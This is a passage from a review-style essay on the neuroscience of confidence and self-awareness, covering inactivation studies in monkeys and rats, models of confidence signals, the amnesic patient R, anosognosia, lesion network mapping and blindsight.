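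One monkey received 0.8 millilitres of drink for a correct answer with a high bet, and nothing but a ten-second time-out for an error with a high bet. A low bet paid 0.6 millilitres after a correct answer and 0.5 after an error. If p is her chance of being right, the high bet pays more on average when

0.8p > 0.6p + 0.5(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 71%, or somewhat higher if she minds the time-out. To do well, she needed some estimate of how likely she was to be right.

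The researchers measured the quality of the bets mainly with the phi coefficient, a correlation between being correct and betting high. If a monkey gets 40 of 60 trials right and bets high on 26 of those 40 and on 6 of the 20 errors, her phi is 0.33. It would be 0 if she bet at random and 1 if she bet high after every correct answer and low after every error.

Brain scans showed that two areas of the prefrontal cortex were more active before high bets than before low ones. One, mostly in area 9 on the upper surface, was active when the monkeys remembered any of the first three pictures. The other was further back, in area 6, and was active when they remembered the last picture. The researchers then injected muscimol into one area or the other, on both sides of the brain, and tested the monkeys 30 to 90 minutes later.

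Silencing area 9 made bets less informative for the first three pictures but not for the last one, while silencing area 6 made them less informative only for the last one. Neither injection impaired recognition, and salt water injected in the same places had no effect on betting. This is a double dissociation between two kinds of confidence, and it held for meta-d′ minus d′ as well as for phi (p = 0.039 and 0.007).

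The evidence is weaker for area 6 than for area 9. Each session had about 60 trials after the injection, and half of them tested a picture from the list. If the four list positions were tested equally often, only seven or eight trials per session tested the last picture, or about 70 over the nine sessions with area 6 silenced. The loss on those trials only just reached significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.046), while the loss from silencing area 9 was much clearer (p = 0.0014).

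In 2018 the same group reported another selective loss after silencing a third area, the frontal pole (area 10). The monkeys could still tell that a picture was new, but their bets on those answers became less informative. Their bets on pictures they had seen did not change. The abstract, which Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Neuroscience and the Awareness of Ignorance* reprints, describes the lost ability as awareness of one's own ignorance. That description is broader than the result, which concerns only bets on unfamiliar pictures.

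Permanent damage has similar effects. *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) compared three monkeys that had lost the upper dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, three that had lost the orbitofrontal cortex, and normal monkeys. Only the dorsolateral damage impaired monitoring of memory. But the study used reaction times as a stand-in for confidence, and in Miyamoto's monkeys reaction times did not predict the bets.

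Reaction times may also mask a loss of metacognition, because a monkey that can no longer sense how strong its memory is can still notice that it answered slowly and bet low. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance* (2022), magnetic pulses to area 46d, another dorsolateral area, affected monkeys' metacognition but not their performance. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review from December 2024, notes that the monkeys used their own reaction times as a cue only when the pulses had disrupted this area.

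### Choosing a test in advance

Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues asked whether monkeys can judge their own performance before they act (*Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, 2026). Each trial offered two clouds of moving dots. The white cloud guaranteed a reward for a correct answer, but as few as 3% of its dots moved together, so its direction could be very hard to judge. The blue cloud was easy to judge, but a correct answer might earn nothing, and the number of dots showed the chance of a reward. After the monkey picked a cloud, the computer rotated that cloud by 90 degrees, and the monkey judged whether it was moving left or right. The rotation prevented the monkey from preparing its answer while choosing.

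To choose well, a monkey had to compare its own chance of success on the white cloud with the odds of a reward on the blue one. In 80 sessions with three macaques, the researchers used focused ultrasound to disrupt two areas in the lower part of the prefrontal cortex. After disruption of area 45a, the monkeys no longer favoured the white cloud when they were likely to succeed, and even tended to avoid it. After disruption of area 47/12o, the odds of a reward on the blue cloud had less influence on their choices. Neither disruption made them worse at judging the direction of the dots.

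Only the first of these losses concerns metacognition, because the second involves the odds on the blue cloud, which are a fact about the world. The second loss is useful mainly as a control, since it makes it unlikely that the ultrasound at 45a simply left the monkeys unmotivated or unable to compare two options.

Among white clouds of equal difficulty, the monkeys were more accurate on those they had turned down good odds to take (p = 0.013). This suggests that they had some sense of how well they would do on that particular trial, and were not judging only how orderly the white dots looked. In people, a single area of the anterior prefrontal cortex seems to handle both kinds of estimate, so the number of monitors may differ between species.

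### The pulvinar and the orbitofrontal cortex

The pulvinar is a group of nuclei in the thalamus that connects to most of the visual cortex. In 2013 Yutaka Komura and colleagues recorded from it while monkeys categorised moving dots. *Cerebral hierarchies*, an article about the pulvinar and predictive processing, reports that about 30% of the neurons fired more when the monkeys behaved as if they were sure, whichever answer they gave. When the monkeys could opt out for a smaller reward, low firing predicted that they would opt out, even when the stimuli were identical. Silencing the pulvinar with muscimol made them opt out more often but did not make their answers less accurate.

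These monkeys became less willing to answer, but this does not show that their confidence had become less informative. A spatial bias could also explain part of the effect, which occurred only for targets on the side opposite the injection. In *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit* (2024), two macaques with the pulvinar silenced on one side became less likely to select stimuli on the opposite side, although they could still discriminate them about as well as before. An animal with this bias might opt out to avoid a target it saw clearly.

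*Cerebral hierarchies* interprets Komura's neurons as encoding expected precision, which would make the pulvinar a candidate for the small nucleus that could carry the hyper-model in beautiful loop theory. Because perception uses the same precision settings, the theory seems to predict that silencing the pulvinar would reduce both accuracy and confidence. Accuracy survived, but the settings hardly affect it when there is only one source of evidence. Suppose the evidence favours "up" with log-odds of 2, or a confidence of 88%. If the brain halves the precision it assigns to that evidence, the log-odds fall to 1 and confidence to 73%, but "up" is still the better answer. Accuracy would suffer only if the monkey had to weigh two sources against each other, such as a blurred picture and a clear sound. Silencing the pulvinar during such a task would test the theory much better.

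The main study in rats is by Armin Lak and colleagues. In 2014, they had rats sniff a mixture of two odours and go left or right depending on which was stronger. The rats then waited for a reward, normally waiting longer after correct choices. When the researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex with muscimol, waiting times no longer tracked accuracy as they had before, but the choices were just as accurate.

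A waiting task also requires a sense of time, which the orbitofrontal cortex may support. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity* (August 2026), eight mice normally adjusted when they responded to suit the context, but largely stopped doing so after muscimol silenced this region. Lak's rats may therefore have known how sure they were but failed to adjust their waiting time to match.

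*Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* (2019) reports that silencing the amygdala shortened rats' waits in all conditions, which could be mere impatience. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex made the waits insensitive to how clear the stimulus had been, which looks more like a loss of confidence information.

### Choice and confidence shifting together

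If confidence instead arises in the circuit that makes the decision, there may be no separate region to silence. The classic evidence for this view comes from a 2009 study by Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen, who recorded from the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex that helps direct eye movements. Monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and answered by looking at one of two targets. As *Metacognition in human decision-making* explains, neurons linked to the target the monkey will choose fire faster as evidence accumulates, while those linked to the other target fire more slowly.

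On some trials, Kiani and Shadlen added a third target with a small but certain reward. When the monkeys chose it, the neurons' firing had usually stayed between the levels typical of the two answers. The same neurons therefore encoded both the choice and the confidence in it.

This is a localisation test, so it can't show that the monkeys' confidence depended on these neurons. Their choices may not have depended on them either. In 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues silenced the same area, and monkeys judged motion almost as well as before.

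In 2014, Christopher Fetsch and colleagues passed tiny currents through area MT, where neurons respond to particular directions of motion, while monkeys did a similar task with an opt-out. According to *Playing the electric light orchestra*, the current biased the monkeys' choices towards the direction the stimulated neurons respond to most, but it did not lower their confidence overall. The monkeys behaved almost as if the dots had moved differently.

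Suppose the monkeys had based their confidence on separate evidence about the dots. A monkey that the current pushed towards answering "right" would then have had a confidence signal that still favoured "left", and should have opted out more often. This did not happen. However, area MT is an early stage that supplies later areas with information about motion, so the current would have biased both the decision and a separate monitor that received its information from MT. The experiment therefore counts against a monitor with its own source of evidence, but not against one that uses the same evidence at a later stage.

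The 2018 follow-up used light to suppress small groups of MT neurons and again found that choice and confidence shifted together. The effects faded over tens of minutes, presumably because downstream areas learned to rely less on the suppressed neurons. Similar adaptation could explain why any muscimol study found no impairment, since testing in those studies may start half an hour after the injection.

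Confidence can also diverge from accuracy without any monitor. *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence* (2016) tested this by making the motion of the dots more erratic without changing its average strength. People and monkeys became more confident, while their accuracy hardly fell over much of the range.

A single noisy signal can produce this effect. Suppose the signal averages 0.25 when the dots move right and −0.25 when they move left, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The animal chooses a direction by the signal's sign and feels sure when the signal is above 1.5 or below −1.5. It is correct 60% of the time and sure 15% of the time. If the noise rises to 1.3, it is correct 58% of the time and sure 26% of the time. An experimenter who saw confidence change a lot and accuracy hardly at all might infer that the animal has a separate monitor, even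 though its answers and its confidence come from the same signal.

### One signal or two

Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw set out the alternatives mathematically in 2017. In their first-order model, the brain bases both the choice and the confidence on the same signal, X. Suppose X averages 1 when "right" is correct and −1 when "left" is correct, with noise of 1, and that the two are equally likely. The brain chooses "right" if X is above zero, and its confidence is

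1 / (1 + e<sup>−2|X|</sup>)

If X is 0.5, for example, confidence is 73%. Confidence can't fall below 50%, because the brain always picks the answer X favours. An animal like this can't think it has probably just made a mistake, however unsure it is.

People notice their own mistakes, often immediately. One explanation is that evidence keeps arriving after the choice, so that the signal X changes sign. Fleming and Daw call this a post-decisional model, and it still needs only one signal. Their second-order model has two signals, one for the choice and one for confidence, with noise that may be partly shared. The part of the brain that computes confidence has no direct access to the choice signal, so it has to infer how reliable the choice was from its own signal and the choice itself.

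Suppose the two signals have independent noise and the averages given above. The animal chooses "right", but the confidence signal is −1. On its own, that signal implies only a 12% chance that "right" is correct. But the choice is evidence too, because the animal would choose "right" on 84% of trials when that is correct and on 16% when it is not. Combining the two gives

(0.12 × 0.84) / (0.12 × 0.84 + 0.88 × 0.16) ≈ 0.42

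The animal should therefore conclude that it probably made an error. If an experimenter added noise only to the second signal, the animal's confidence would become less informative, but its choices would stay the same.

Miyamoto's silencing impaired the bets alone, but this does not establish a second signal. A first-order brain also needs a step that turns X into a bet, and silencing that step would have the same effect. Miyamoto and colleagues describe their two areas as places where the brain "reads out" confidence in a memory. The parietal recordings are compatible with this, since the deciding circuit could contain the information and the prefrontal cortex could be needed to use it.

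Some evidence from people supports the second-order model. Fleming and colleagues stimulated the premotor cortex to activate the movement for the answer that the person had not chosen, and this reduced confidence in correct answers. The visual input was the same, so confidence must also have drawn on information about the action, as the second-order model allows.

### Several monitors or one network

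Six regions now have some claim to be necessary for confidence or for the behaviour that expresses it.

| Region disrupted | Animals | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Area 9 | Two macaques | Bets on the first three pictures |
| Area 6 | The same two macaques | Bets on the last picture |
| Area 10 | Macaques | Bets on pictures never seen |
| Area 45a | Three macaques | Estimates of their own future success |
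| Pulvinar | Monkeys | Willingness to answer about moving dots |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | Rats | Waiting after a choice between odours |

In every case the answers were about as accurate as before. This is good evidence that animals have processes for confidence that can fail while first-order performance stays intact. The selective losses in the memory task, like the one in the human patients who judged dots and words, are also evidence against a single small module.

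The brain might therefore have many specialised monitors, but some of the specialities look too narrow. In the memory task, the third picture appeared only 1.2 seconds before the fourth, and it seems unlikely that a separate monitor evolved for each. More plausibly, the last picture is still active in the brain when the test comes, while the monkey has to retrieve the earlier ones, and these two kinds of memory feed into a common network at different points. Silencing one entry point would then impair only the bets on one kind of memory.

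The scans are consistent with either view. When the monkeys bet high on an early picture, activity in area 9 was coupled with activity in the lower parietal lobe. When they bet high on the last picture, activity in area 6 was coupled with activity in the upper parietal lobe. Miyamoto and colleagues interpret this as two parallel streams. But areas 9 and 10 also have strong functional connections with each other, and Juntendo University suggests they cooperate.

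Silencing areas 9 and 6 in the same session would help to decide between higher-order theories and distributed self-modelling accounts. The important trials are those with pictures the monkey has never seen, because silencing either area alone does not impair the monkey's bets on those trials.

| Picture tested | Area 9 alone | Area 6 alone | Both, if the monitors are separate | Both, if they form one network |
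|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the first three | Loss | No loss | Same loss as from area 9 | Larger loss |
| The last | No loss | Loss | Same loss as from area 6 | Larger loss |
| Never seen | No loss | No loss | No loss | Loss |

The doses would have to be low enough that a single injection did not reduce the bets to guesswork, since otherwise a double injection could not show a larger loss. A comparison session should silence area 9 together with an unrelated prefrontal area of the same size, to check whether any large injection makes monkeys bet carelessly. If the double injection did not impair bets on new pictures, the researchers should also silence area 10 and add a visual task, because a network with enough spare capacity could keep working without two of its parts.

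The monkeys' recognition performance would distinguish the theories. If silencing the network made bets of every kind uninformative but the monkeys still recognised the pictures perfectly, the network would be a monitor spread over several areas, which a higher-order theorist could easily accept. If recognition instead deteriorated along with the bets as more of the network was silenced, and metacognitive efficiency also fell, the result would favour distributed self-modelling accounts.

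Even a perfect version of this experiment could not show what the animals experienced, because monkeys and rats cannot say what they saw or remembered. Miyamoto's monkeys took five months to learn the betting task, and they learned which coloured target tended to bring a reward. When a monkey with area 9 silenced picks the right picture and then bets badly, its bets would be the same whether it remembers the picture vividly but cannot use that memory to bet, or picks correctly without any experience of remembering, much as people with blindsight point to things they say they cannot see.

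## Self-awareness after widespread damage, and unawareness of deficits

Unlike monkeys, people can describe themselves, so a person who has lost several of the brain regions that neuroscientists associate with the self is unusually informative. In 1980, herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral brain infection, caused such damage in a 28-year-old man known as R, or Roger. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues tested him in his fifties for *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* (2012).

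R has lost about 90% of his insula, a fold of cortex that receives signals from inside the body, and about 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex. The infection also destroyed the right medial prefrontal cortex, part of the left, and both hippocampi, which are needed to form new memories. R has severe amnesia and can't smell or taste, but his intelligence is normal and most people who meet him notice nothing wrong.

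Several theories imply that such a person should have lost much of his self-awareness. The neuroscientist A. D. Craig, for example, proposed that the insula is the basis of all human awareness.

### R's test results

An experimenter secretly rubbed black eye shadow on R's nose, waited 15 minutes, and then sat him in front of a mirror. He noticed the mark and wiped it off. He also sorted 32 photographs, half of which included him, without error on two consecutive days. When the researchers cropped the photographs to show only his face, without hair or clothes, he recognised himself in only 8 of 16, but he never mistook anyone else for himself.

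Two tests measured R's sense of causing his own actions. People normally find their own tickling weaker than someone else's, and so did R on five of the six body parts tested (he felt nothing on his knees either way). In the other test, he moved a box across a screen with a mouse while the researchers secretly varied how much of the time he controlled it. Over 50 trials, his ratings of his control followed his actual control and were within the normal range at every level of control.

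R filled in the same personality questionnaire twice, a year apart, and his answers were slightly more consistent than those of 53 healthy people (reliability of 0.75 against 0.71). But he described himself as introverted, whereas his mother and sister described him as more extraverted. His family said he had been more reserved before the illness, so he seems to have been describing himself as he was in 1980. A self-image that he can't update will be stable, so the consistency of his answers is poor evidence that he monitors himself well.

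In a two-hour interview, R described himself as a "normal person with a bad memory". When the interviewer asked what people might not know about themselves, he laughed and replied, "How can I tell you what I don't know?"

He knows about some of his deficits but not others. He and two researchers who knew him well rated his abilities on a 43-item questionnaire. His ratings were much higher than theirs on eight items, including smell, taste and five items about memory. When blindfolded, he could not smell a lemon held under his nose. Once he could see the lemon, he said he could smell it and explained that "sight makes things easier".

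Philippi and colleagues concluded that most aspects of self-awareness do not require the three damaged regions. They added that their findings are compatible with self-awareness emerging from interactions among many areas, including the brainstem, the thalamus and the posteromedial cortex, which lies on the inner surface towards the back of the brain.

### What the case rules out

R's case is strong evidence against Craig's proposal. A small patch of normal-looking tissue survives in his left insula, but it makes up less than a tenth of the whole, and brain scans showed none of the usual correlations between its activity and that of other regions. Philippi and colleagues know of a second patient who lost the entire insula on both sides and was still self-aware.

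R's bodily feelings have survived too. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015), he held his hand in ice water four times. He gave the highest possible pain rating three times and pulled his hand out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for healthy men. In an earlier experiment, he could feel a drug making his heart pound, but he lost this ability when his skin was numbed, while healthy people kept it. He had apparently been relying on sensations from the skin, whereas healthy people also have another route.

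He had almost 30 years to recover before these tests, although caregivers reported that basic aspects of his self-awareness seemed intact within two weeks of the injury. Philippi and colleagues add that if other regions did take over, the lost ones were not necessary. That holds for a brain that has had time to adapt, but it doesn't show which regions support self-awareness in a healthy brain.

The case is much weaker evidence against the higher-order theories in this debate. Their proponents usually place the monitor in the lateral prefrontal cortex or the frontal pole, and R's left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is intact. His frontal pole is harder to assess because Philippi and colleagues measured the surviving tissue in the insula and the anterior cingulate, but not there. They found extensive damage to the white matter on the right, starting at the frontal pole, so a monitor in that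 area might have lost some of its connections.

The tests could also have missed a serious loss of metacognition. Feinstein and colleagues describe R's metacognition as normal, but nobody in these studies asked him to rate his confidence in a long series of answers. The patients with anterior prefrontal damage would probably also have done well in an interview like R's, since it took 200 trials of judging dots to reveal their impairment. Testing R on the same dot and word tasks and measuring his frontal pole would make his case far more useful.

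R's case also does not show that self-awareness is distributed. Even if three regions are unnecessary, a single region elsewhere could still be essential. The posteromedial cortex is one candidate, since it survived in R and its activity was still correlated with that of other parietal areas.

Distributed self-modelling accounts also need to explain R's preserved self-awareness. In Metzinger's theory, the self-model draws partly on the state of the heart and gut, so it should have deteriorated when R lost most of his insula, which processes signals from these organs. Other routes for these signals, such as the one through his skin, may have limited the loss.

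R was, however, unaware of having lost the sense of smell, which fits a distributed account better. People with a bad cold know that they can't smell, and Philippi and colleagues suggest that this is because the brain areas for smell are still there to detect that input is missing. R lost those areas, and with them the means of noticing the loss. If this is right, people know whether their sense of smell is working through the smell system itself, not through a separate monitor.

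### Unawareness of paralysis

Neurologists call a patient's unawareness of a deficit anosognosia. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski chose the term in the early twentieth century for patients who did not know that one side of their body was paralysed. As Gainotti (2026) recounts in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, Babinski noticed that the damage was usually in the right hemisphere, and thought some patients might be protecting themselves from a painful truth. About a third of people with right-hemisphere damage have anosognosia at first, but only 5% have it six months later.

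Patients with anosognosia are unaware of a deficit, such as paralysis. By definition they have already lost the ability in question, so their cases can't show that monitoring can fail while the monitored ability stays intact. But many people with the same paralysis know about it, so the paralysis alone can't explain the unawareness. Researchers can look for the extra damage by comparing patients who know they are paralysed with those who don't.

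Early comparisons linked unawareness of deficits to localised brain damage. According to *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness*, Berti and colleagues found in 2005 that the damage was in areas that monitor movement, such as the premotor cortex, while Karnath and colleagues emphasised the posterior insula.

A much larger study supports neither as the sole site. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (Pacella, Foulon and colleagues, 2019) compared 95 people who were unaware of their paralysis with 79 who were aware. All had a paralysed or nearly paralysed left arm after a stroke in the right hemisphere. Patients counted as unaware only if they did not mention the paralysis even when asked about the arm's strength. Some acknowledged it once a doctor demonstrated it, and others never did.

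The researchers estimated which fibres each stroke had cut and found that unaware patients tended to have lost connections in three networks:

| Network | What its connections link | Its suggested contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Premotor loop | The striatum, deep in the brain, with frontal areas that prepare movements | Noticing that a movement failed |
| Limbic system | The amygdala and hippocampus with the cingulate cortex | Updating beliefs about oneself |
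| Ventral attention network | The junction of the temporal and parietal lobes with the lower frontal cortex | Noticing that the paralysis matters |

Pacella and colleagues then used Bayes factors, which compare how well two statistical models predict the same data. Their starting model used age, the size of the stroke and other symptoms, such as neglect. Adding the disconnection of any one of the four tracts in these networks improved the prediction by a factor of between 180 and 571, whereas adding damage to the insula improved it by a factor of only 1.2. The best model included all four tracts and damage to the insula, the striatum and the temporal pole. The researchers conclude that awareness of movement requires all three networks to work together. In a smaller study, *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2020), Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues also attribute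 the disorder to damage in several networks.

This evidence is about groups, so the best model for 174 people doesn't show that every unaware patient has lost all three networks. Neighbouring tracts also tend to be damaged together, because a stroke usually affects the territory of one artery. The researchers inferred the disconnections from the position of each stroke, mostly on CT scans, and did not measure the patients' own fibres. Even so, the study undermines the claim in *The neurological implications of metacognition* that anosognosia shows how "focal brain damage can eliminate self-awareness".

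### How different injuries can cause the same unawareness

Suppose a lifetime of experience makes a person 16 times as confident that their left arm works as that it doesn't. After a stroke paralyses the arm, evidence of the paralysis from each of three networks divides these odds by eight. With all three networks intact, the odds fall to 16/512, or about 3%, and the person knows that the arm is paralysed. The table shows what happens if the stroke also disconnects some of the networks.

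| Networks disconnected | Probability the person gives to "my arm works" |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Any one | 20% |
| Any two | 67% |
| All three | 94% |

Two patients could have strokes in different places, one disconnecting the first two networks and the other the last two, and both would believe that the arm works. Losing only one network would not be enough to cause this belief. We would expect this from a distributed self-model, in which many parts correct the person's picture of their own body.

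But the three networks might send their evidence to a single region, or hub, that combines it. Destroying that hub would also raise the probability to 94%. Most strokes would miss a small hub and cut some of the connections leading to it, so the patients' injuries would look equally scattered whether or not a hub existed. To test for one, researchers would need patients with damage confined to the suspected hub. If those patients were as unaware of their deficits as people with large strokes, the hub would be essential.

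Unawareness of blindness (Anton syndrome) also follows different injuries. It usually occurs after damage to the visual cortex on both sides, but in *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia*, Barojas-Alvarez, Longoria-Ibarrola and colleagues (2021) argue that this damage is not enough on its own and that injury to the right frontal and parietal lobes may also contribute. In *Anton's Syndrome following Callosal Disconnection*, Abutalebi, Arcari and colleagues (2007) describe a patient whose stroke was confined to the left occipital lobe and the fibres connecting the two hemispheres. The stroke had apparently disconnected the right visual cortex without destroying it.

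### The search for a shared network

Kletenik, Gaudet and colleagues (2023), in *Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia*, looked for a hub that unawareness of blindness and unawareness of paralysis might share. They collected 267 lesions from published cases of vision loss or weakness, in patients with and without awareness of the problem. They then used lesion network mapping, which draws on resting brain scans of 1,000 healthy people, to find the regions whose activity normally rises and falls with activity at each lesion's location. This method can show that lesions in different places are connected to the same region.

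The lesions in patients unaware of their vision loss were connected to visual association cortex and the posterior cingulate. The lesions in patients unaware of their weakness were connected to the insula, the supplementary motor area and the anterior cingulate. Both groups of lesions were connected to the hippocampus and the precuneus, which is part of the posteromedial cortex. Kletenik told Medical Xpress (2023) that memory regions are needed because a person notices blindness by comparing what they see now with what they remember being able to see.

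R is a problem for the hippocampal part of this explanation. He has no working hippocampus on either side, yet he knows his memory is bad. His precuneus survived, so it could still be a hub. But magnetic stimulation of the precuneus impairs confidence about memories and not about perceptions, which would be odd if all self-knowledge passed through it.

*Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) also criticises the method itself, showing that the basic procedure amounts to adding up rows of a single table of correlations from healthy brains. Suppose a well-connected region H has a correlation of 0.6 with each of A, B and C, which have correlations of only 0.1 with one another. If the patients with some symptom have lesions in A and B, the average correlation with the lesioned regions is 0.6 for H and 0.1 for C.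 If their lesions are in B and C instead, H again averages 0.6, so it scores highest whatever the symptom is.

Real data show a similar pattern. When van den Heuvel and colleagues randomly shuffled the locations of lesions from several published studies, the new maps closely resembled the originals. They also re-examined 102 published maps for many different conditions and found that regions such as the insula, anterior cingulate and frontal cortex appeared in up to 74% of them.

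Kletenik and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they compared patients who were aware of a deficit with patients who were not. In the example, H would score 0.6 in both groups and drop out of the comparison. But a real hub is never equally connected to every region, so a slight difference in where the two groups' strokes occurred could make it appear in the results again. Van den Heuvel and colleagues also criticise versions of the method that take symptoms into account. The insula and anterior cingulate are therefore the most doubtful part of Kletenik's result. The hippocampus and precuneus are not among the regions that van den Heuvel and colleagues say turn up for almost every condition.

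Pini, Bisio and colleagues asked the same question that year and found a different answer. *Convergence of Visual and Motor Awareness in Human Parietal Cortex* (2023) reports that both kinds of unawareness involve disconnection within upper frontal and parietal regions that serve attention and movement. A conference abstract from the same group, *Visual and Motor Anosognosia* by Monai, Palacino and colleagues, lists 16 people with Anton syndrome, 16 with partial vision loss, 28 who were unaware of their paralysis and 35 who were aware of theirs. The people with partial vision loss had damage on only one side of the brain, so the researchers copied each lesion onto the other side to create an artificial comparison group.

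The two studies agree that each kind of unawareness involves regions specific to vision or movement, as well as something common to both kinds, but they don't agree on what that common element is. Kletenik and colleagues reused lesions from Pacella's study, so the two studies aren't independent evidence about unawareness of paralysis.

### Aware of one deficit but not another

If one monitor tracked everything, a patient who had lost it should be unaware of every deficit. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia with preserved awareness of complete cortical blindness* describes a 51-year-old woman who did not know that she was paralysed but realised almost immediately that she had gone blind. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* summarises a study by Jehkonen and colleagues in which 10 of 57 stroke patients knew about their weakness but not about their neglect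 of one side of space. Only two showed the reverse pattern, so the evidence for this double dissociation comes from very few people.

Brain damage can impair some knowledge of a limb while sparing other knowledge of the same limb. *What is Mine?* (Invernizzi, Gandola and colleagues, 2013) reports on five people who denied that a paralysed limb was theirs but knew that it was paralysed. Their strokes had spared most of the areas that Berti and colleagues associated with unawareness of paralysis.

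These selective losses fit either several specialised monitors or a distributed self-model in which each part mainly contributes knowledge about its own function. R's system for smell seems to have contributed in this way.

In Anton syndrome, a person whose visual cortex no longer works may insist that they can see and describe things that aren't there. If they represent themselves as seeing when they have no visual state to represent, this is radical misrepresentation, and Rosenthal and Brown should expect them to have visual experiences. On Lau's higher-order theory, they might be mistaking imagined scenes for real ones, if enough of their visual system survives to imagine them. They might also have no visual experience and only hold an outdated belief about their eyesight. R's claim to smell the lemon leaves the same possibilities open, because people can sincerely report an experience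 whether they are having one or only believe that they are.

### Does the damage have a consistent location?

Reviews of self-awareness after brain injury cover a wider range of deficits, such as poor memory or planning, and find no lesion location that reliably predicts unawareness. In *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*, Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues (2026) estimate that 30–50% of people have impaired self-awareness after a moderate or severe injury. They cite Dromer and colleagues, who reviewed 95 studies and concluded that interactions within brain networks matter more than where the lesion is.

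The brain-imaging evidence behind such conclusions is thin. Terneusen, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Correlates of Impaired Self-awareness of Deficits after Acquired Brain Injury*, screened 4,658 titles and found only eight suitable studies, after excluding those that dealt only with physical deficits. In studies that compared patients' descriptions of themselves with descriptions by relatives or carers, unawareness tended to accompany right frontal damage and diffuse white-matter damage. In one of these studies, unawareness had a correlation of 0.44 with right frontal damage (p = 0.055) and 0.29 with left frontal damage. These figures imply a sample of about 20 patients, so the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

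Sigala and colleagues nevertheless name the anterior cingulate and the anterior insula as the regions most consistently implicated in research on unawareness of deficits. R lost nearly all of both regions, yet he still knows who he is and that his memory is poor. Both findings can hold if damage to these regions makes unawareness more likely but doesn't always cause it. R was also tested mostly on recognising himself and his own actions, whereas the reviews are about whether people know what they can no longer do.

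A patient can be unaware of a deficit for reasons that have little to do with monitoring. In one model that Sigala and colleagues discuss, a person becomes aware of a deficit by noticing that a performance fell short of expectations and then remembering it. Someone with amnesia could notice every mistake as it happened and still tell a doctor the next day that nothing was wrong. Higher-order theories of consciousness concern how the brain represents its present states, so this patient's higher-order representations could be normal. To separate failures of monitoring from failures of memory, researchers could ask people with impaired self-awareness to rate their confidence after every answer in a long task, and later ask them how well they had done.

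## Whether losing confidence judgements means losing experience

Most removal studies measure confidence, or some behaviour that expresses it, but the theories are about experience. A person who can no longer tell their right answers from their wrong ones might still see as vividly as before. Losing confidence judgements is therefore evidence about experience only if confidence judgements and experience tend to fail together.

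### Accurate guesses without seeing

The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz, who coined the word "blindsight", asked patients to guess about stimuli in the blind part of their visual field. After each guess, they pressed one of his "commentary keys" to report whether they had consciously seen the stimulus or answered on some other basis.

Sceptics suspected that patients with blindsight had weak but otherwise normal vision and were reluctant to call it seeing. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) reply in *A little history goes a long way* that the patients are worse at detecting stimuli than one would expect from their accuracy in forced choices, and that normal vision near its threshold doesn't show this gap. Monkeys show the same gap after surgical removal of the whole primary visual cortex, so surviving parts of it can't explain the gap.

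In blindsight, signals from the eye still reach other visual areas by routes that bypass the damaged primary visual cortex. Weiskrantz suggested that these signals do not reach the prefrontal cortex normally. Consistent with this, in a patient with blindsight in only part of the visual field, the prefrontal cortex was more active when the patient consciously saw the stimulus. But the injury also changes the first-order state. A recurrent processing theorist can say that experience disappears because the other visual areas no longer exchange signals with the primary visual cortex. LeDoux and colleagues object that some patients without a primary visual cortex occasionally have visual experiences. Whichever side is right, blindsight is not a case in which only a higher-order representation is lost.

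Patients with "type 2" blindsight feel that something has happened but say that the feeling is nothing like seeing. *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence* (Rausch and Zehetleitner, 2016) says that some of these patients are fairly confident in their answers and may even bet as much money on stimuli in the blind half of the visual field as on equally difficult ones in the intact half. If these patients describe themselves correctly, they have lost visual experience but kept their confidence judgements. Other researchers doubt the descriptions because some patients admit to a little visual experience when questioned carefully.

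### Equal accuracy, unequal seeing

Some people with blindsight are right more than 80% of the time while believing that they are guessing, but their brains differ from healthy brains in many ways. In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, Lau and Passingham (2006) therefore looked for a milder form of blindsight in healthy volunteers. They flashed a square or a diamond, followed by a mask that fitted around its outline. The volunteers said which shape had appeared, and then whether they had seen it or guessed.

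With this kind of mask, accuracy falls as the delay before the mask increases and then recovers, so two different delays can give the same accuracy. People identified the shape about equally often at delays of 33 and 100 milliseconds, but at 33 milliseconds they were more likely to say they had guessed. Lau and Passingham called this relative blindsight.

They also scanned the volunteers' brains. The only region more active at the longer delay was the middle of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. According to excerpts from the paper in Bownds's *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (2006), parietal activity was higher when people answered correctly but did not differ significantly between the two delays, even with lenient statistics. One would expect this if the parietal cortex helps people answer and the prefrontal cortex helps them be aware of what they see.

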